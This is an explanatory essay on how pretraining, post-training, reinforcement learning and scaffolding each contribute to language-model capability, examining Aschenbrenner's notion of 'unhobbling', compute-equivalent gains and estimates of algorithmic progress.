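# Unhobbling: how reinforcement learning and scaffolding add capability to a pretrained AI model, and what a rival can copy

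## From pretraining to a working AI system

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more of it, a small piece at a time. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a very large body of general text (pretraining), then use narrower material to shape particular behaviour (post-training). They then add software so that people can use the model, which is therefore only one part of the product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of the model GPT-5 and the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

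For years, most progress came from making pretraining larger. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, coined the word "unhobbling" for gains of this kind. The shift raises the questions of how much of a finished system's ability comes from each stage and which stages a rival can copy.

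The stages are easier to tell apart when we follow a single task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a piece of software. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives a small real example from a Python mathematics library. A 3,093-line file sorts equations into types before the library tries to solve them. One branch of the code assigns an equation to a type in which all the powers must be the same, but never checks that they are. The repair adds one condition to one line, and most of the work is finding that line.

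### Pretraining

Pretraining begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training maximises the sum of log P(token | all tokens before it) over the whole text (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

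To give a high probability to the right next line of a Python file, the model has to learn a good deal about Python and about what programmers do with it.

The amount of computing that pretraining takes is easiest to see in a model whose developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI with 32 billion weights, which was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of its pretraining. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) takes from earlier work on scaling, estimates it as about 6 × weights × tokens. For Olmo 3 that gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute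 that tracks computing trends, lists the peak speed of an Nvidia H800 chip as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one chip at full speed would need about 34 years. Real training runs do not reach full speed. Olmo 3 managed about 41% of its chips' peak, and at that rate one H800 would need about 80 years. The Allen Institute used 512 chips and later 1,024, and the main part of pretraining took about six weeks.

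Generations of models are usually compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of 1,000,000, or six orders of magnitude, between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining near the end of pretraining, to train the model on longer text. Pretraining usually works on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which are too short to hold the file with the equation bug, let alone the repository around it. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA continued training on stretches of 256,000 tokens. The data included whole repositories, histories of code changes, logs from failed builds, and a small share of transcripts of AI agents programming. They then gave models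 with and without this stage the same further training on worked examples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests to check each repair, the smaller of their two models scored 64.5% with midtraining and 60.7% without it.

SWE-bench scores appear throughout the literature and deserve some caution. The bugs come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the answers in training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tool company Cursor, says that OpenAI stopped reporting results on the Verified set after it found evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference repairs from memory. The tasks are also small. Cursor gives a median of 7 to 10 changed lines for two versions of the benchmark, compared with 181 for tasks from its own engineers' work. Comparisons within one experiment, where the same contamination affects both sides, are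 safer than the absolute numbers.

### The base model

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Given a bug report, it continues the text. The continuation may be a fix, but it may equally be a second paragraph of complaint or a reply from another user with the same problem.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, gives an example in which the base model GPT-3 was shown a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam paper. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time. The model could produce the right kind of continuation, but nothing made it do so reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide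 to post-training, describes a base model as having "knowledge without behavior".

### Training on worked examples and on results

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The method is still next-token prediction, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Many developers then add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give answers that human judges, or a model trained to imitate them, rate highly.

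The result is a chat model. If a user pastes in the bug report and the surrounding code, it explains the likely cause and proposes the missing condition. It can still be wrong (InstructGPT's explanation of the list was not quite correct), and the user still has to find the relevant code, apply the change and test it.

In 2022, training a pretrained model to follow instructions took little compute compared with pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning on examples and 60 for training on human preferences, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second kept up for a day.) The two stages together used less than 2% of the pretraining compute, and evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

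In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For the equation bug, the check is a test suite that shows whether the repaired library handles the equations correctly. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to learn from, but the check must reliably recognise a correct one.

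*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports scores at each training stage on 270 bug reports kept out of training. The starting model solved 31.9%, the model after supervised fine-tuning on worked examples 35.2%, and the model after reinforcement learning 43.0%. Reinforcement learning therefore added more than twice as much as fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder outside benchmark, the same three models scored 2.3%, 15.7% and 20.2%, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning. The paper calls its starting model "base", but 31.9% is a high score for a model with no post-training, and it may already reflect some earlier tuning.

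Post-training no longer takes as little compute as it did for InstructGPT. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. Those 21 days used about 4,700 chip-days, or about 12% of the roughly 40,700 used for the main part of pretraining. The share in FLOP would be lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 5 to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

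### The scaffold

A chat model cannot open a file. To turn it into an agent, developers write a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds the results back as new text.

To fix the equation bug, an agent starts by searching the repository for terms from the bug report. It opens the file that looks relevant. The scaffold built by Yang and colleagues shows at most 100 lines at a time, so the agent scrolls to the branch that sorts equations. It writes a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The scaffold checks the new code for certain errors and rejects the edit if it finds any. Then the agent runs tests, reads the output, and goes back to the file if something failed. It submits the code once it judges it ready.

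Scaffolding can greatly improve a model's performance even when its weights don't change. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories. The model solved 1.31% of the tasks when software fetched the files that seemed relevant and prompted it for a repair in one go. With the scaffold, it solved 12.47%, and the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

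The extra money paid for inference compute, the computation used to run a model. Training compute is a one-time expense for each model, but inference compute is an expense on every request. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.2% of SWE-bench Verified, using an average of 24.5 steps and 367,000 tokens per task. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used nearly four times as many tokens and solved 70.3%, so a longer search does not guarantee a better result.

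Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. If a model of Olmo 3's size processed 367,000 tokens once each, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Olmo 3's pretraining used as much compute as about 45 million such tasks. A single repair uses negligible compute by comparison, but a popular product can perform tens of millions of tasks, and reinforcement learning consists largely of attempts at such tasks.

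### Dividing up the credit, and what can be copied

How much each training stage adds depends on the test. In Olmo 3, the base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the finished reasoning model scored 96.2% after extended reinforcement learning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the base model scored from about 71% to 84% across four groups of subjects, and the finished model scored 86.4%. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations were set up differently and the finished model also writes out long reasoning before it answers. Still, post-training seems to have improved the model's mathematics much more than its general knowledge.

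The best evidence from commercial models is indirect. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) at 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3%, both with the same scaffold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that most of the improvement in this period came from post-training, according to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm of industry analysts, claims that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the base model of GPT-4o. If that is right, about 18 months of progress came without a new base model.

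Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence of what post-training adds than they seem. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights solved 38.9% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on programming tasks, while a coding model eight times its size, without that training, solved 9.0% in the same simple scaffold. But the small model was built on a newer generation of base model, so post-training cannot explain the whole gap.

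Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of making the base model, while Interconnects counts it as post-training. The stages also interact. Singhal and colleagues found that measurements on their base models did not reliably predict results after post-training, so they judged midtraining only after a further round of fine-tuning. Cursor did find a link between how well a model predicted code and how well it later did in reinforcement learning, but it tested only three versions of one smaller model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes, by extrapolating from small models, that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of compute as the total grows.

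The base model is the most expensive part of an AI system to build, but also the easiest for a rival to copy when its developer publishes the weights. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages of post-training applied to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model whose weights another developer had made public. Cursor built a commercial model from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pretraining on code and running reinforcement learning inside the scaffold that Cursor's customers use. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. The next version of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

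Cursor could do this because Moonshot had released its model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so a rival sees only the models' outputs and what the companies publish about their methods and scaffolds.

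## What "unhobbling" means

Aschenbrenner introduced the word "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A critical review, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), points out that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in this thesis because he was raising an investment fund around it.

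The essay attributes the progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) to three causes. One is physical compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when better methods reach the same performance with less training compute. Aschenbrenner estimates that gain at 1 to 2 orders of magnitude over the same years. He calls the product of the two "effective compute", which grew by about 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude on these figures.

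The remaining cause is unhobbling. Aschenbrenner argues that pretraining gives a model abilities that it can't apply when people use it in the default way. He compares this to making someone answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people need to work through such a problem on paper, and models also do much better when prompted to write out the steps. He forecast that the four years after GPT-4 would add roughly 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute (range 3 to 6), plus enough unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents.

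### Aschenbrenner's examples

*Situational Awareness* lists six changes that had already unhobbled models by mid-2024.

| Change | Example in the essay |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (preference training) | Raters judged a small model with this training equal to an untrained model more than 100 times larger |
| Chain of thought (reasoning text before the answer) | Worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems |
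| Scaffolding | GPT-4 solves about 2% of SWE-bench alone, and 14–23% with the scaffold of an agent called Devin |
| Tools | ChatGPT can browse the web and run code |
| Longer context | The text a model can take in at once grew from 2,000 tokens (GPT-3) to over 1 million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Later post-training | GPT-4 improved from about 50% to 72% on MATH after its release |

The list mixes different kinds of change. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning, a scaffold and a web browser can all work with unchanged weights, whereas preference training and later post-training change them. The context example compares GPT-3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are different models from different companies, so it doesn't hold the base model fixed. The examples also use different measures. Raters' preferences show how usable a model is, not how many problems it can solve.

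The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 scored 5% on METR's agent tasks as a base model, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with "better posttraining, tools, and agent scaffolding".

The original results support the two ends of that range, but they show more clearly how much each change contributed. METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, such as building a small web server, fixing a faulty machine and making rough numerical estimates. In a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% (±2) and OpenAI's June 2023 version on 30% (±6). METR then added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38% (±6), but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.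 OpenAI's post-training therefore accounted for 26 of the 33 points gained, and METR's tools and scaffolding for at most a quarter of the gain.

The 5% figure is probably too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also chose some of the task families because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least some of their tasks, which would exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it thought full access to the weights might have given substantially better results.

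### The forecast of a move from chatbot to agent

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought models were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and worked in short exchanges without knowing much about the user's job. He expected that by the end of 2027 there would be something like a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could brief like a new employee and leave to work on a project for weeks.

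Part of this has happened. Leading models now reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a benchmark in which an agent receives a small base model and a fixed compute budget and has to post-train the model without human help, choosing the data and training method itself. A 2024 chatbot, which only replied to messages, could not have begun such a task.

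Scaffolds seem to explain less of this shift than the word "agent" suggests. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's default scaffolds, one of which lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. Neither product did better than the defaults, at least with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If a plain loop is enough, training probably put much of these models' ability to work as agents into their weights.

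The forecast of weeks of independent work is less certain. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* looks at agents that had ten hours to post-train a base model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. These are older models, and joelbkr takes the early stopping as a sign that the test did not show all they could do. None of this evidence shows an agent finishing weeks of work alone, but the forecast's deadline is still more than a year away.

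### Neighbouring terms

Unhobbling can be defined as improving what a model achieves in practice by changing its training after pretraining, its inputs or the software around it, while the base model stays the same. Several other terms mean nearly the same thing.

Algorithmic efficiency concerns how the base model is made. If a new architecture reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, the developer can train an equal model for less money or a better one for the same money. Aschenbrenner calls this "within-paradigm" progress. Unhobbling adds capability to the base model after it has been trained.

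Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The word comes up often in safety testing, because a tester who prompts a model badly may conclude that it can't do something dangerous when it can. METR ran its GPT-4 experiments to learn how large a safety margin to add to a test result in case somebody later elicited more ability from the same model, for instance after stealing its weights.

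A capability overhang is the gap between what people currently get from a model and what they could get from it. Unhobbling narrows this gap. People disagree about how large it is at any given time. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant doubts that commercial scaffolds tuned for SWE-bench would bring a larger improvement than moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.

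"Post-training enhancement" is the older term. Davidson (2023) uses it for techniques that improve a model after its initial development, such as web browsing, step-by-step prompting, fine-tuning on selected data and building an agent around the model. Eli and Joel use it the same way in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. The term is more neutral because it doesn't suggest, as "unhobbling" does, that the model already had the ability.

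### A weak reading and a strong one

On a weak reading, unhobbling is any gain that doesn't need a new base model. This is useful for classifying gains but leaves open where the ability came from. On a strong reading, unhobbling only releases an ability the base model already had. If the strong reading is right, a rival with the base model's weights has most of the finished system and lacks only some fairly cheap steps. If it is wrong, later training may add a good deal that the rival would have to rebuild or copy separately.

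Aschenbrenner mostly writes as though he holds the strong view. He speaks of "unlocking latent capabilities" and thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its own errors and plan. But in a footnote he asks why a model would have learned the skills for long projects, since the internet has almost no records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work. He concludes that this will take "a new kind of training", which would mean that the most important unhobbling in his forecast partly involves teaching the model new skills.

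The 2023 paper *LIMA* put the strong reading more directly, proposing that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training only selects a style of answer. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Interconnects rejects the part about style but keeps much of the rest. It compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team has at the start of a season. The team then spends the year on aerodynamics and gains more from that than from the next chassis. The article accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

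Some simple cases show where the two readings come apart.

Someone who can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their head may do it easily on paper. They already knew the method, and the paper only stores the intermediate results. This is the most convincing example for the strong reading, and chain of thought looks similar, since the model's text serves as the paper. But paper doesn't help a person who never learned long multiplication. Kannegieter makes this objection to chain of thought, which works only if the model finds the right intermediate questions and answers each of them correctly.

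**A model with a calculator.** According to Kannegieter, GPT-4 got at most 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. With a calculator it could get nearly all of them right, if it set up the sums correctly. This counts as unhobbling on the weak reading but not on the strong one, because the calculator supplies reliable arithmetic that was never in the weights. The model recognises that a problem needs arithmetic, types the right expression and uses the result. Kannegieter argues more generally that access to tools doesn't make a model better at judging which one to use or whether to trust the output. Some of his evidence against the models of 2024 is out of date, but the distinction still holds.

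Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on internal records that were not in its earlier training data. The weak reading applies, because the model can now answer questions about the records with the same base model as before. The strong reading does not, because no prompt could have produced those facts earlier. A related example in *Situational Awareness* is less clear-cut. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, and the model translated into it about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The model got its knowledge of Kalamang from the books, but it already had the ability to learn a language from books, which is arguably more impressive.

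DeepMind's AlphaZero had no pretraining. It started from random weights and learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The weak reading doesn't apply here, because a random network has no existing skill at chess. Reinforcement learning can therefore create ability, at least where the rules are exact and every game has a clear result. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also does so in a language model.

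AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo is closer to today's language models, because it first imitated expert human games and then played against itself. Aschenbrenner discusses it as a model for overcoming a shortage of training text, and he thinks an equivalent of the self-play stage will be the key to surpassing human intelligence. His essay therefore presents reinforcement learning both as a small finishing step that releases existing skill and as the main source of skill that no human has.

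### Units and double counting

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, and algorithmic efficiency is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so the two can be multiplied. Unhobbling has no natural unit, so an increase of 26 percentage points on METR's tasks can't be added to 4 orders of magnitude of compute, or even to an increase of 22 points on MATH. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the paper in which Davidson defines post-training enhancements, similarly notes that nobody can say how 10% more accuracy on competition maths compares with 10% more on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

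Aschenbrenner accepts most of this. He leaves unhobbling out of his totals for effective compute and admits that it is hard to put on the same scale. Yet he introduces all three causes as things to trace "in units of effective compute", and he suggests that algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, may account for most of the current gains. This can confuse readers. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, for example, says that he estimates the effect of unhobbling and reports it as effective compute.

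The usual way to compare such improvements is to convert them into training compute. Davidson's paper estimates how much more training compute would have given the same improvement, and calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain. This makes gains on different benchmarks comparable, but the result still depends on the task. Writing out the steps may help as much as ten times the training compute would on maths problems, but not help at all with recalling a date. Some improvements have no compute equivalent, because no amount of pretraining compute would let a model without a browser report this morning's news.

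Aschenbrenner's categories also overlap, so the same gain can appear in two of them. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, *Situational Awareness* estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell by nearly a factor of 1,000 in under two years. The calculation, in a footnote, starts from Minerva, a Google model that reached 50.3% by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost fell by a factor of 20 from Minerva to GPT-4 and by a factor of 30 from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, or 600 in all. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash both went through post-training, which accounts for some of their skill at maths. Better post-training therefore lowers the cost in his efficiency example and also appears in his list of unhobblings.

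This affects his totals less than it might seem, because the rate he uses for algorithmic efficiency, about half an order of magnitude per year, comes from separate studies of image recognition and language modelling. He offers the MATH example only to show that large savings are possible. Longer context is harder to classify, since he lists it under unhobbling but in the same entry calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

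### A test for latent ability

The most serious objection to the strong reading is that "latent" may have no testable meaning. Whenever a model fails at something, a defender can reply that it is still hobbled, so no failure would ever count against the claim. The concept of a capability is also unsettled. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that evaluating capabilities has become its own research field without anyone examining what it means for a model to have one.

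Recent papers use different tests for whether a model already has a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability of success, with one threshold for tasks that are practically impossible for the model and another for tasks it does reliably, so a lucky guess doesn't count as an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts falls between the two thresholds, and much of the argument over reinforcement learning is about such problems.

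It is more useful to ask how small an intervention could bring out the ability. If a one-line prompt turns failure into success, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If the model needs a million worked solutions to succeed, those solutions probably supplied much of the ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a precise measure. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the weights:

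C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, each of which adds to its length. Without access to the model, the shortest program has length C(T_δ). The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information about the task that the model already contains.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program that size is roughly as long as a short paragraph, so it can't contain much mathematics. With the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the best score any program reached was 67.6% after pretraining,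 but only 1.1% from random weights.

Other results fit the strong reading less well. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. An ability can therefore be mostly latent at one level of performance and need a great deal of new information at a higher one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled point at which an intervention stops being small, so they report the whole curve. Their program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

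Program length is also a weak test because it ignores how long the program runs. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a loop for self-play. Given enough compute, it can turn a network with random weights into an excellent chess player, as AlphaZero did. Judged by length alone, the skill would seem to require very little, even though the network had none of it at the start.

A fair test of whether an ability is latent therefore has to limit the intervention's compute as well as its information, and it needs a model with random weights as a control. An ability is latent to the extent that an intervention small in both respects brings it out of the pretrained model but not out of the control. Step-by-step prompting passes this test for the problems it helps with. Fine-tuning on unseen facts fails because the intervention has to contain the facts, so it grows with their number.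 AlphaZero fails because its training used too much compute. Testing a model that has been given a calculator requires a second control, which is to remove the calculator and see which part of the work the model was doing.

Reinforcement learning on a language model is harder to classify. The instructions can be short, since a set of problems and a program to check the answers may be enough, but the training can use a lot of compute, as the extended run for Olmo 3 did. The finished skill could come from the pretrained model or from the practice that followed.

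## Measuring the gain from better methods in units of compute

A developer or a rival will want to know how much a technique improves a model, whether the technique creates an ability or only brings one out. Compute-equivalent gain expresses that improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would match it, which researchers can estimate because they know roughly how performance rises with training compute. In December 2023, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas used it to compare fourteen techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

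### Compute-equivalent gain

A researcher takes a model trained with an amount of compute C and records its score on a benchmark. The researcher then adds the technique being measured, records the higher score, and estimates how much training compute (C′) it would have taken to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked for cases where a small model that used a technique beat a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain from the technique. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a verifier, a copy of the model trained to judge whether a solution is correct, picked the one to submit. This small model beat the version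 with 175 billion weights, which had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain from verification was therefore at least 26-fold on that benchmark.

The survey sorts the techniques into five classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining compute) | Inference cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
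| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifier with 100 candidates | Over 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
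| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Toolformer had a translation tool too, and still gained nothing at translation.

Epoch AI headlines its summary of the study with the claim that some techniques match "5 to 20x more compute at less than 1% the cost". That fairly describes a typical result, although the same page later gives a range of 5 to 30. The cost covers only the compute for additional training, not the researchers' time or the higher cost of every answer. With the verifier, the higher cost per answer is the larger expense for anyone with many users. Minerva's fine-tuning also cost far more than 1%.

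These results come from older models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Leading models now reason at length by default, so asking one to think step by step would presumably add much less than a ninefold gain. Newer estimates for post-training are scarce. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two besides Davidson's. In one, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of 10 on benchmarks such as MATH. The other is an informal figure of 3 times per year from Anthropic, which gives no reasoning for it.

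### Flat curves and inflated gains

When no convenient pair of models exists, researchers estimate C′ from a curve of score against training compute. Suppose the score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that adds Δ points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(Δ/s)

If a benchmark score rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds 7 points is equivalent to using 10^0.7, or about 5, times the compute. If the curve has flattened to 2 points per tenfold increase, the same 7-point gain is nominally equivalent to 10^3.5, or more than 3,000, times the compute.

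A flatter curve also magnifies measurement error. If the true improvement could be anywhere from 5 to 9 points, the gain is between about 3 and 8 on the steeper curve and between about 300 and 30,000 on the flatter one.

A curve can flatten because models are close to the maximum score, or because the questions are so hard that a larger model still can't answer them. It can also flatten because the larger models had poor training. PaLM's largest version saw too little data for its size, so it improved less than it should have, and any technique compared with it looks better than it is. Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with models that probably didn't have this problem. It came out between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, compared with over 9 in their main estimate. (The newer set of benchmarks also contained less maths, where chain of thought helps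 most.)

Chain of thought helped more on the eighth benchmark, AQuA, than on the others, but its calculated gain there was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. Without chain of thought, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the curve sloped downwards and the formula converted a higher score into less compute.

The estimated gain for a single system can vary widely between benchmarks. Minerva's developers combined fine-tuning with a majority vote over many answers. Using a straight-line fit, Davidson and colleagues estimated that this combination was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 on grade-school maths, 12 on the science questions in MMLU, 2,400 on university science problems and 1,200,000 on MATH. The last figure is more than 100 times the factor by which training compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They consider some of these estimates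 implausibly high and suspect that a straight line doesn't describe the real curve.

A compute-equivalent gain is therefore informative only on a benchmark where models without the technique still improve steadily with scale. Reports should also include the original scores, so that readers can tell whether a large gain means the technique helped a lot or scaling helped very little.

The choice of benchmark can exaggerate a technique's gain even when the curve is steep. InstructGPT has a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, measured by which answers human judges preferred. But it was trained to satisfy exactly those preferences, and it gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks.

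### How fast methods improve each year

The same reasoning gives a yearly rate of progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold in a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to last year's methods.

AI researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They take the total improvement in models, subtract the part due to more compute, and credit the rest to better methods. The remainder therefore includes cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and training aimed at the benchmark itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic efficiency to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth that remains after they account for labour and capital.

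An early estimate came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a figure depends on the target. The contribution of better methods seems small if early methods can reach the target with somewhat more compute, but accounts for nearly all the progress if the target is so hard that early methods may never reach it with any realistic amount. Hernandez and Brown similarly noted that the calculated gain would be astronomical for abilities that have only just become possible.

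The best-known figure for language models is about 3 times per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper starts from a standard formula for a model's error L at predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had seen more data. They then fitted the growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pretraining only.

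The estimate is also very uncertain. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times per year. The essay's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that the calculation assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues that correcting this assumption could make the estimate much lower.

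Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, so that the result would not depend on one benchmark's ceiling. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 per year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

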